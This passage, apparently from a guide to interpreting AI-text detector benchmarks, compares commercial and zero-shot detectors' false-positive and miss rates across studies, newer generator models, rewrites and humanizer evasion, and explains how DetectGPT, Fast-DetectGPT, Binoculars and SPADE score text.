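Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate it will accept, and then compare how many AI texts each detector misses within that cap. This is equivalent to comparing TPR at a fixed FPR. It lets the institution limit wrongful flags without having to understand each vendor's scoring scale.

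The ranges below run from the best to the worst result among the generators, and for AUROC also among the kinds of writing:

| Detector | AUROC | Human texts flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI texts missed, threshold 0.5 | AI texts missed, 1% cap | AI texts missed, 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.998–1.000 | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.1–0.35% |
| Originality.ai | 0.984–1.000 | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.4–14% | 0.8–23% |
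| GPTZero | 0.960–1.000 | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 0.40–0.78 | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

Originality.ai shows why the threshold matters. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4, although its AUROC on them was never below 0.984. Loosening the threshold to the 1% cap on false positives reduced the misses to 14%.

The RoBERTa row is odd because the detector flagged 95% of the human texts and at least 98% of the AI texts at a threshold of 0.5. The tester may have read its "human" score as its "AI" score, in which case the detector actually passed nearly everything as human. Correcting that mistake would only raise the AUROC from 0.40 to 0.60, so the detector would still perform poorly.

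Jabarian and Imas also tested a 0.01% cap on the false positive rate, but 1,992 human texts are too few to measure a rate that low. A single false positive among them is a rate of 0.05%, which is the rate Pangram had at this cap. Even at the 0.5% cap, the result depends on about ten texts.

In another analysis, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold separately for each kind of writing, choosing the value that maximises TPR − FPR. At those thresholds, Pangram flagged at most 0.75% of the human texts in any one kind of writing, Originality.ai 2.2%, GPTZero 2.4% and RoBERTa 78%. However, they chose the thresholds using the same texts they tested on. Pangram's thresholds were 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, which no user could have guessed in advance.

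To test evasion, they ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to avoid detection. At the same thresholds, Pangram missed at most 5% of any kind of rewritten text, while Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of the human texts and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the kind of writing. Pangram was also the cheapest, at 2.3 cents per AI passage caught, followed by Originality.ai at 4.2 cents and GPTZero at 5.7 cents.

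All the human passages came from public sources. Emi and Spero used several of the same sources, including Amazon, Yelp and Project Gutenberg, for Pangram's benchmark. The vendors may have trained on some of these passages or on similar texts, so the error rates could be higher on writing that has never been online.

### GPTZero's objection

GPTZero missed 100% of AI texts at the 0.5% cap on false positives because of the scores that Jabarian and Imas used. The detector flagged the same 0.7% of human texts (about 14 passages) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those texts were tied near the top of the scale, so the only way to get below 0.7% was to flag nothing.

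GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in the matter, objects that the researchers used the wrong field from its API. They used the average of the sentence-level AI probabilities, as the paper's appendix confirms, but GPTZero says that whole documents should be judged by a separate document-level probability. GPTZero also says that the researchers did not contact the company about this.

GPTZero then published its own run on the same texts, using the verdict its users see first. It reports one false positive for each detector, and 52 missed AI texts for itself against 85 for Pangram, out of 7,968. That is a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Besides changing the field, GPTZero used a December 2025 model, several months newer than the benchmark, and counted "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" as correct detections. GPTZero's objection is a good reason to disregard the 100% figure, but the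 rerun does not show that GPTZero is the better detector.

The two tools disagree more on ordinary newspaper articles than these results suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the "AI" articles human and 10 of the "human" articles AI or mixed. Nobody knows the true origin of these articles, so the test cannot show which detector was right. Journalists may also have edited AI drafts or used AI for part of an article, and the benchmark included no such articles.

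### What happens when a new model appears

All the tests so far used models available at the time. Nakajima and Mizuno examined how well a detector detects text from later models. They took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, dated from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract.

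They fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors on different selections of these rewrites. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a calibration set of thousands of other human abstracts from the journal. They repeated every experiment ten times, splitting the papers differently into training and test sets each time.

| Rewrites used for training | Rewrites caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| The version being judged | median 99.9% |
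| That version and the vendor's earlier ones | median 99.3% |
| The vendor's earlier versions only | at least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| GPT-4 only, never updated | at most 0.6% for every OpenAI version from GPT-5 on |

Meta published the model Muse-Glimmer in August 2026. A detector trained on its rewrites caught 97.4% of them, while one trained on Meta's three earlier versions caught 3.8%. By contrast, detectors trained on the predecessors of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous release, had caught 99.2% of Maverick's rewrites. Performance held up through most releases and fell sharply at two, rather than declining gradually as the detectors aged.

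Loosening the threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate helped only partly. Detectors trained on earlier versions then caught 58% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 14% of the Muse-Glimmer ones.

Newer training data can also make a detector worse on older models. The detectors trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of the GPT-4 rewrites. A model's vendor mattered less than its generation. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time.

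OpenAI's 2019 detector, used as supplied, did worst. At a 1% false-positive rate, its median true-positive rate was 0.1%, so it flagged human abstracts about ten times as often as AI rewrites. Its median AUROC was 0.55. The 95% accuracy that OpenAI measured on GPT-2 text doesn't show how well the detector works today.

### The vocabulary explanation

Nakajima and Mizuno's explanation is that a detector learns a model's favourite words, and fails when a new model has different ones. To measure this, they pooled all the rewrites by each version and calculated how often each word occurred. They then compared the word frequencies P and Q of two versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

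JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) is the sum over all words of P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)). The JSD is 0 if two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If two models use only the words *show* and *reveal*, and one writes *show* 90% of the time and the other 10%, then M is 50% for each word and the JSD is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53.

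Across the 253 pairs of versions, detectors trained on one version tended to have a lower detection rate on the other when the two diverged more. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. It was still −0.80 after adjusting for the time between releases and differences in vendor and length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors from the same vendor.

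Two people who read 80 of the rewrites noticed such differences. Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the original in 28 of 40 abstracts, while GPT-5 did so in 7. GPT-5 added em dashes in 13 of 40, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

Results from a much simpler detector support the explanation. It used only the words that occur in each sentence, with no neural network. When trained on earlier versions, it caught 4.4% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 1.8% of the Muse-Glimmer ones. This does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures, since a new model's sentence structure may change along with its words. But the measure needs only a sample of the new model's text, so a detector's owner could use it to decide which releases need a new test.

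The results also depend on the prompt. In a smaller run of the experiment, with about 500 abstracts, detectors trained on the version being judged caught a median of 97% of rewrites made through key points. The median was 76% when the prompt asked the model only to improve the abstract's clarity and coherence. Lighter editing presumably keeps more of the author's words.

### Why not train on everything?

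One remedy is to cover every known model. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 single-version detectors on each abstract and flagged it if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, they would have flagged 1 − 0.99²³ = 20.6%. The actual rate was lower because some human abstracts set off several detectors.

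A single detector trained on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but it missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites even though its training data included examples of them. Training it on every available rewrite, instead of one per paper, did not help.

Setting one threshold for the 23 detectors together worked better. Nakajima and Mizuno converted each detector's score for an abstract to a percentile of that detector's scores on human abstracts, then set the threshold on the highest of the 23 percentiles. The combined detector flagged 1.1% of the human abstracts and caught a median of 99.3% of the rewrites, but it missed 16% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Anyone who counts a flag from any of several detectors as a positive result needs to measure the false-positive rate of the combination.

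### What Pangram and its competitors miss

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, the default version in September 2026. Pangram's accuracy matters in practice because NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used the tool in 2026 to screen its position paper track. The conference rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the track, without review.

Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, a false-positive rate of 0.02% (95% interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). Its miss rate varied widely with the model that wrote the text. Of 400 rewrites by each model, it labelled 26 by GPT-5 (6.5%) and 319 by Muse-Glimmer (79.8%) as fully human-written. These counts favour Pangram because they treat a label of "AI-assisted" as a catch. It missed 45% of the rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

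Pangram's miss rate had no significant relation to a model's release date, so age alone doesn't explain the pattern. But timing is a likely cause for Muse-Glimmer. Epoch AI had already tested Pangram 3.3.2 in June 2026, and Meta did not publish Muse-Glimmer until August. Pangram cannot have trained version 3.3.2 on Muse-Glimmer's text unless it changed the detector without changing the version number. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, so the figures do not describe later versions such as Pangram 4.1.

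Epoch AI tested different prompts instead of new models. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, all written before 2022 and split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote passages from two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt was a short request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". The style-imitation prompt gave the model five passages by one of the 99 authors and asked for a new piece in the same style.

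| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, basic prompt (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, style imitation (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Scientific passages missed, style imitation (of 99) | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

All three detectors were nearly perfect on text written from a basic prompt. When the prompt included five sample passages to imitate, one text in ten got past the better two detectors. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a catch would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

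A detector with no false positives in 495 passages may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the passages were independent, a true rate of 0.6% would produce no false positives about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is larger than this because each author contributed five passages.

### What carries over to a new use

Pangram's results from these three studies are enough to separate the figures that hold up from those that don't:

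| Test | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, topic prompt, threshold 0.5 | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7% |
| Epoch AI, basic prompt | 0 of 495 | 0% |
| Epoch AI, style imitation | the same 495 | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8% |

The false-positive rate stayed close to zero in novels, reviews, blogs and scientific papers. The release of a new language model such as Muse-Glimmer does not change this rate as long as the detector and its threshold stay the same, because it does not change what people had already written. But false-positive rates can differ between groups of writers, so the result may not hold for others. All the human texts in the table were old and public, many had been professionally edited, and none was a new, unpublished student essay.

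One vendor's false positive rate can be stable across tests while another's varies. Originality.ai flagged about 0.1% of the human texts in Jabarian and Imas's study and 4% of those in Epoch AI's later test. For fiction, it flagged 0.25% of Jabarian and Imas's novel excerpts, at the threshold chosen for them, and 10% of Epoch AI's human fiction. The two tests used different product versions, thresholds and texts, any of which could explain the gap.

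The share of AI text that a detector catches is much less durable. It applies to the generators, prompts and kinds of writing in the test, and a single new model can reduce it from above 99% to below 4%. A flag can still be informative after a new model appears, provided that the false-positive rate was measured on text by similar writers. But a verdict of "human" is weak evidence if nobody has tested the detector on the models that the writer could have used.

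Retesting a detector takes less work than building one. Testers need to remeasure the false-positive rate on human texts only if the vendor updates the product. For each important new model, a few hundred texts written with realistic prompts are enough to show whether detection has collapsed. With 400 texts, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's test of Pangram, a measured miss rate of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

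## Reading the figures for zero-shot detectors based on word probabilities

Zero-shot detectors based on word probabilities run a text through an existing language model, called the scoring model, and calculate how well it predicts the text's words. Unlike trained classifiers, they don't need examples of AI text, which can become obsolete when a new language model appears. The best-known ones are DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Their published results are excellent but hold only for certain scoring models and certain kinds of AI text.

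### Four simple scores

Take the words "She opened the letter" and a model that gives *door* a probability of 0.50, *letter* 0.25, *box* 0.15 and *window* 0.10, as in the earlier example. A detector can calculate four numbers for the last word:

- its log probability, ln 0.25 = −1.39
- its rank among the model's predictions, which is 2
- its log-rank, ln 2 = 0.69
- the entropy of the prediction, which is 1.21 in natural logarithms (1.74 bits) whichever word follows

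The detector then averages one of these numbers over all the tokens. Using log-rank instead of rank keeps a few very rare words from dominating the average.

AI text tends to have higher log probabilities and ranks closer to 1 than human text. If a language model draws the last word at random from the probabilities above, the word's log probability averages −1.21. If the model always picks *door*, the average is −0.69. A novelist who needs each of the four words equally often averages −1.57. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast-DetectGPT* that the difference arises because a language model reproduces the habits of many writers taken together, while each person chooses words for a particular meaning. The scoring model can be different from the one that wrote the text, because language models learn from similar collections of human writing and so make similar predictions.

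Entropy is less dependable. Bao and colleagues followed Mitchell and colleagues in treating high average entropy as a sign of AI. They got an AUROC of 0.27 on text by ChatGPT, so low entropy would have been the better sign.

All four scores are computed without the prompt, so AI text written in response to an unusual prompt can look human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem and illustrate it with a few sentences they had GPT-4 write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words are predictable given the prompt, but without it "capybara" and "astrophysics" are an unlikely pair. The text's average surprise (its log probability per token with the minus sign removed) was 2.20, well above the mean for both human and AI texts, so a detector using log probability alone would classify it as human. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT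 and Binoculars try to correct for this by comparing the text's score with the scores the scoring model would give alternative wordings.

### How DetectGPT works

DetectGPT tests whether small changes make a passage less probable. An AI passage consists of words that its generator rated highly, so most replacements should lower its probability. A person chose the words of a human passage by other standards, and a replacement may raise or lower the probability. The procedure has seven steps:

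1. Mask randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words until 15% of the words are hidden.
2. Have T5, a language model that fills gaps in text, replace them.
3. Repeat this to get about 100 variants of the passage.
4. Calculate the log probability of the original and of each variant with the scoring model.
5. Subtract the variants' mean from the original's log probability.
6. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the variants' log probabilities.
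7. Flag the passage if the final number is above the threshold.

For a passage x with k variants x̃₁ to x̃ₖ, the drop in log probability and the normalised score are:

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) Σ log p(x̃ᵢ)

z(x) = d(x) / s

Here p is the probability under the scoring model and s is the standard deviation from step 6. Mitchell and colleagues chose two-word gaps after also trying gaps of five and ten words on separate news articles. Accuracy rose with the number of variants and levelled off at 100. Dividing by s typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC.

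An invented example with four variants per passage shows the calculation. The log probabilities are averages per token.

| | AI passage | Human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.10 | −1.90 |
| Variants | −2.25, −2.31, −2.19, −2.33 | −1.85, −1.98, −1.92, −1.89 |
| Mean of the variants | −2.27 | −1.91 |
| Drop, d | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation, s | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Score, z | 2.7 | 0.2 |

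A threshold of 1 separates the two passages. The simple log-probability score would rank them in the wrong order, because the human passage is more predictable.

The "probability curvature" in the full title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper refers to how log probability changes between a passage and slightly different versions of it. An AI passage tends to be near a peak, where any small change in wording lowers its log probability. With a human passage, it is more likely that some changes raise the log probability and others lower it.

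In mathematical terms, let f be the log probability and H the matrix of its second derivatives at x, which describes how f curves in every direction. For a small step z,

zᵀHz ≈ f(x + z) + f(x − z) − 2f(x)

If the components of z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of zᵀHz is the trace of H, the sum of the curvatures along all the axes. If z and −z are also equally likely, then f(x + z) and f(x − z) have the same average, so

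f(x) − E[f(x + z)] ≈ −½ tr(H)

The left-hand side has the same form as DetectGPT's drop d, so a large drop indicates strongly negative curvature, as at the top of a hill.

The argument requires a continuous space, and words do not form one, so Mitchell and colleagues assume that T5's replacements act like small random steps in a space of meanings. Their experiments give this assumption some support. Detection improved with larger versions of T5, which fill gaps more sensibly, and was poor when random words filled the gaps. Random words make almost any passage less probable, whether a person or a model wrote it.

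### What DetectGPT's results measure

Mitchell and colleagues' main test used news articles from the XSum dataset, Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD and stories from WritingPrompts. They gave each generator the first 30 tokens of a human text and let it continue. The table gives the average AUROC for five generators with 1.5 to 20 billion weights:

| Score | News (XSum) | Wikipedia (SQuAD) | Stories (WritingPrompts) |
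|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log probability | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

On average, DetectGPT was clearly better than log-rank on news but hardly better on stories. The results also varied by generator. On news by GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five generators, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for log-rank, the best of the simple scores. On Wikipedia paragraphs by the same model, DetectGPT reached only 0.79, against 0.76 for log-rank, and on stories log-rank was slightly ahead (0.95 against 0.93). On Wikipedia paragraphs by the much smaller GPT-2, DetectGPT reached 0.99.

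The paper also compares DetectGPT with OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors on text from two models with 175 billion weights, GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 Jumbo. DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.83 and that of the larger RoBERTa detector was 0.82. The near-tie combines opposite results:

| | Medical answers (PubMedQA) | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, GPT-3 text | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-large, GPT-3 text | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
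| DetectGPT, Jurassic-2 text | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa-large, Jurassic-2 text | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The classifier did better on news and stories, while DetectGPT did better on medical answers. In another test, the RoBERTa detectors failed completely on German news, while DetectGPT did about as well as on English. The main advantage of a zero-shot method is that it has no training examples, so the text it checks doesn't have to resemble them.

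The tests were small, with 500 examples per dataset in the main comparison and 150 for the two largest models. Even with 150 texts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.02. All the figures are AUROCs, which don't give the true-positive rate at a specific false-positive rate. If the scores for human and AI text followed bell curves of equal width, AUROCs of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.83 would correspond to true-positive rates of 63%, 37% and 16% at a 1% false-positive rate.

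### When another model does the scoring

In all these tests, the model that wrote the AI texts also scored them, which researchers call the white-box setting. The tester must know which model to suspect and be able to get log probabilities from it, but doesn't need access to its weights. When the paper appeared, OpenAI's API provided log probabilities for GPT-3 but not for ChatGPT. A teacher with an essay of unknown origin can meet neither condition and has to score it with a substitute model.

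Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on all nine pairings of three generators with three scoring models, and it worked best when a model scored its own text. Bao and colleagues tested more generators, using GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, to score all the text. For four other generators, DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.85, down from 0.95 when each generator scored its own text. For text by GPT-4, it was 0.62. In a 2026 test by Wu and colleagues, with GPT-2 as the scoring model, DetectGPT averaged 0.49 on student essays, which is no better than guessing.

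DetectGPT loses its advantage without access to the generator. A plausible reason is that it depends on a passage's exact wording, and two models that both give the passage a fairly high probability may still differ in which wording of it they rate most probable.

### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each word with its alternatives

DetectGPT is also slow, because the scoring model has to process every variant separately. Bao and colleagues replaced the rewritten passages with alternatives for single tokens. At each position, Fast-DetectGPT compares the log probability of the actual token with those of the tokens that a model might have chosen there, given the same preceding words. The score is:

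d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average total log probability of random alternatives, and σ is the standard deviation of that total. The alternatives can come from a second model, called the sampling model, or from the scoring model itself. If they come from the scoring model, μ is minus the sum of the entropies at all positions. The numerator is then the text's log probability plus the sum of these entropies, which combines two of the simple scores.

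Suppose a text contains 100 positions at which the model makes the same prediction as for "She opened the". The average log probability of a random draw is −1.21 and its standard deviation is 0.576, so μ = −120.8 and σ = 0.576 × √100 = 5.76. A text that uses *door* 50 times, *letter* 25 times, *box* 15 times and *window* 10 times matches the model's expectations exactly and scores 0. A text that uses them 60, 25, 10 and 5 times has a log probability of −106.7 and scores (−106.7 + 120.8) / 5.76 = 2.4. Bao and colleagues found typical scores of about 3 for AI passages and close to 0 for human ones. (They describe this as positive curvature, although it corresponds to the peak that Mitchell and colleagues call negative curvature.)

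One pass through the text gives the model's predictions at every position. On the same news articles, the calculation took under 4 minutes, while DetectGPT needed 22 hours. Fast-DetectGPT also ranked texts better:

| Generator and scoring model | Mean log probability | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, each scoring its own text | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT, scored by GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
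| GPT-4, scored by GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The first row averages AUROCs on news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, with 500 AI texts per dataset. The other two rows use news, stories and medical answers, with 150 AI texts per dataset and generator. In those two rows, Fast-DetectGPT took its alternatives from GPT-J. With a substitute scoring model, the simple log probability did better than DetectGPT, and on ChatGPT text it was nearly as good as Fast-DetectGPT.

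The abstract of *Fast-DetectGPT* reports a relative improvement of around 75% over DetectGPT. The AUROC rose by 0.03, from 0.9554 to 0.9887, which closed about 75% of the gap between DetectGPT's score and a perfect score of 1: (0.9887 − 0.9554) / (1 − 0.9554) ≈ 75%.

At a 1% false-positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories. At 10%, it caught 98% of ChatGPT's stories and 89% of GPT-4's. The test had only about 150 human stories, so the 87% figure is imprecise.

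### Binoculars: dividing surprise by expected surprise

Binoculars uses two closely related models. By default these are Falcon-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version with further training in following instructions. If p stands for the first model's probabilities, q for the second's, and L for the number of tokens, the score is:

B = [−(1/L) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ)] / [−(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)]

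All the probabilities depend on the preceding tokens, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. The numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the actual tokens are under Falcon-7B-Instruct. The denominator is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable tokens chosen by Falcon-7B at the same positions would be under Falcon-7B-Instruct. Binoculars takes the ratio of these two quantities, while Fast-DetectGPT, when it uses two models, subtracts one from the other and divides the difference by a standard deviation.

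A low score indicates AI. Human texts average about 1, and Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901. The capybara text had a surprise of 2.20, but the expected surprise at its unusual positions was also high, about 3.0. Its score was therefore 2.20 / 3.0 = 0.73, which is below the threshold, so Binoculars correctly flagged it, while DetectGPT classified it as human.

The correction doesn't help with texts that the scoring models have memorised. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76 because both models could predict its wording. It flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried, including Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech.

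The best-known claim for Binoculars is that it detects over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The test used three existing datasets with equal numbers of human and ChatGPT texts:

| Test set | Binoculars, 0.01% FPR | Binoculars, 1% FPR | Perplexity alone, 0.01% FPR | Perplexity alone, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95% | 100% | 65% | 90% |
| Stories | 93% | 96% | 86% | 94% |
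| Student essays | 98% | 99% | 78% | 88% |

Dividing by the cross-perplexity helped most where the false-positive limit was strictest. But the news set contained only 2,500 human articles, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one text in 10,000. The 95% is therefore the share of AI articles that looked more like AI than every human article in the set. With no false positives among 2,500 articles, the true rate could be as high as 0.12%. Hans and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.901 to maximise accuracy on their reference texts, so it does not correspond to a 0.01% false-positive rate.

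*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* also contains two very different results for GPT-4. At a fixed threshold, Binoculars caught 90% of the GPT-4 answers in Open Orca, a public collection of prompts and answers. When Hans and colleagues had GPT-4 answer prompts from the same collection afresh in March 2024, Binoculars caught only 54 of 129 (42%), compared with 125 of 129 answers by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They don't explain why the two GPT-4 results differ. GPT-4 had probably changed between the two samples, so a detection rate reported for "GPT-4" without a version or date could refer to either one.

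Binoculars also missed most AI text in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, although it rarely flagged human text in those languages. Hans and colleagues suspect it missed so much because the Falcon models it uses are too weak in those languages.

### Why both methods miss rewritten abstracts

By 2026, reported true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from above 95% to below 5%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Binoculars detected 97% of ChatGPT's essays but only 4% of its short answers to factual questions, with GPT-2 as the scoring model both times. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Binoculars with the Falcon models its developers recommend, and its median true-positive rate was 2.5% on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions. Fast-DetectGPT, with GPT-Neo-2.7B as its only model, had a median of 4.3%. The median AUROCs were 0.67 for Binoculars and 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT, so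 a better threshold would not have made either method accurate.

Three explanations are possible: the generators were newer, they rewrote human texts instead of writing freely, and the texts were scientific. The table compares older with newer generators, and all kinds of writing with scientific abstracts:

| Comparison | FPR | Fast-DetectGPT catches | Binoculars catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts rewritten by models older than GPT-5 → by GPT-5 and later models, medians (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 1% | 8.5% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 0.65% |
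| Average of eight kinds of writing → scientific abstracts only (Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*) | 5% | 25% → 32% | 37% → 51% |

Whether a model rewrote a text or wrote one from a prompt appears to matter most. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of the stories that ChatGPT wrote from a prompt and Binoculars caught 96%, but neither caught even a third of any model's rewritten abstracts. Those tests also differ in the kind of text. Perrone and Romano's comparison in *ARB*, described earlier, used the same models for both tasks, and both methods again caught far fewer of the rewritten texts. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, both methods caught 0.1% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-4, the oldest OpenAI model tested. Yet Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.96 on stories that GPT-4 wrote from a prompt in Bao and colleagues' test.

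The capybara problem may explain why. A rewrite keeps much of what the human author chose to say. Depending on the model, Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites kept on average 75% to 90% of the numbers in the original abstracts and 70% to 87% of the capitalised names and terms. A scoring model that has not seen the original gives these details as low a probability in the rewrite as in the human text. Paraphrasing AI text to evade detection also tends to lower detection rates.

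The median detection rates for abstracts rewritten by models older than GPT-5 were already below 10%. For GPT-5 and models released around the same time or later, the median fell to about a third of its earlier level with Fast-DetectGPT and to less than a tenth with Binoculars. The decline was uneven, since the highest rate for any model version was 30%, for Binoculars on Llama 4 Maverick from 2025, while the rate for the 2023 version of GPT-4 was among the lowest. These figures are all for rewritten text. Wu and colleagues tested older models, so the high rates they found on essays don't show how well the methods detect essays that a current model writes from scratch.

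Scientific prose explains little, if any, of the result on Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on RAID, a benchmark with eight kinds of writing, and found abstracts easier than average. On the EvoBench benchmark, both methods caught about half of the AI-written peer reviews at a 5% false-positive rate, but less than a quarter of the AI-written texts in the medical PubMed set. Bao and colleagues had also found medical answers harder than news or stories. So the type of scientific text matters, and abstracts are not unusually hard. Memorisation remains a possible explanation. Some of Nakajima and Mizuno's human abstracts may be in the scoring models' training data, which would make human abstracts look more like AI text and require a stricter threshold. None of these studies isolated that effect.

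The comparisons use different texts, generators and false-positive rates, so their effects do not add up to exact shares of the total loss.

### A newer scoring model can be a worse one

It might seem that a detector using GPT-Neo or Falcon needs only a more modern scoring model. Jiang and colleagues tested this on RAID and EvoBench. The table shows the average share of AI texts that each method caught at a 5% false-positive rate:

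| Scoring model | Mean log probability | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B (2023) | 19% | 45% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 22% | 59% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 29% | 28% | 35% |

Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B halved Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate, and Binoculars' rate fell almost as much. Jiang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that Qwen3-8B's training in reasoning and following instructions made its word probabilities less suitable for these methods. Because detection rates can change this much, anyone who changes the scoring model needs to measure both error rates again, even though the formula stays the same. A figure for Binoculars is of little use without the names of the two models used.

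With Qwen3-8B, the choice of measure changes which method looks best. On RAID, mean log probability had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.78 versus 0.72), but at a 5% false-positive rate it caught 8% of the AI texts, while Binoculars caught 37%.

### Training a detector on word probabilities

Qwen3-8B's probabilities do contain useful information about who wrote a text. Jiang and colleagues extracted it with SPADE, a detector that learns two "soft prompts". A soft prompt is a series of numbers that the model processes before the text, as it would process a written prompt. One makes AI texts more probable and the other makes human texts more probable, while the model itself stays unchanged. SPADE's score is the difference between the text's log probabilities under the two:

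score = log q(x | AI prompt) − log q(x | human prompt)

This method is another way to address the capybara problem, in which AI text written from an unusual prompt can look human because its words are improbable when scored without that prompt. The detector can't know the real prompt, so it uses a learned substitute for prompts in general.

Jiang and colleagues trained SPADE on texts from nine families of language models and tested it on the two benchmarks, which were not in its training data. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 93% of the AI texts in EvoBench and 84% of those in RAID. Binoculars, with the same scoring model, caught 33% and 37%. SPADE takes 0.14 seconds per document on one graphics processor, about half as long as Binoculars, which has to run two models.

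SPADE is no longer zero-shot, since it learns from labelled human and AI texts, so its performance may depend on what its training covered. Its F1 was 99.5% when it was trained on German and tested on English, but 64% the other way round. It was also less effective on text from models without instruction training, and its training set included no such text. Its main results are for a 5% false-positive rate, five times the rate at which Nakajima and Mizuno tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, so these results do not show whether SPADE would catch more of the rewritten abstracts than those detectors did.

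## Reading the figures for language models asked who wrote a text

A tester can also ask a language model who wrote a text instead of using word probabilities. By November 2026, the strongest models did this about as well as the best commercial detector on English texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. They were less reliable on human writing that AI had polished.

### One text and a fixed prompt

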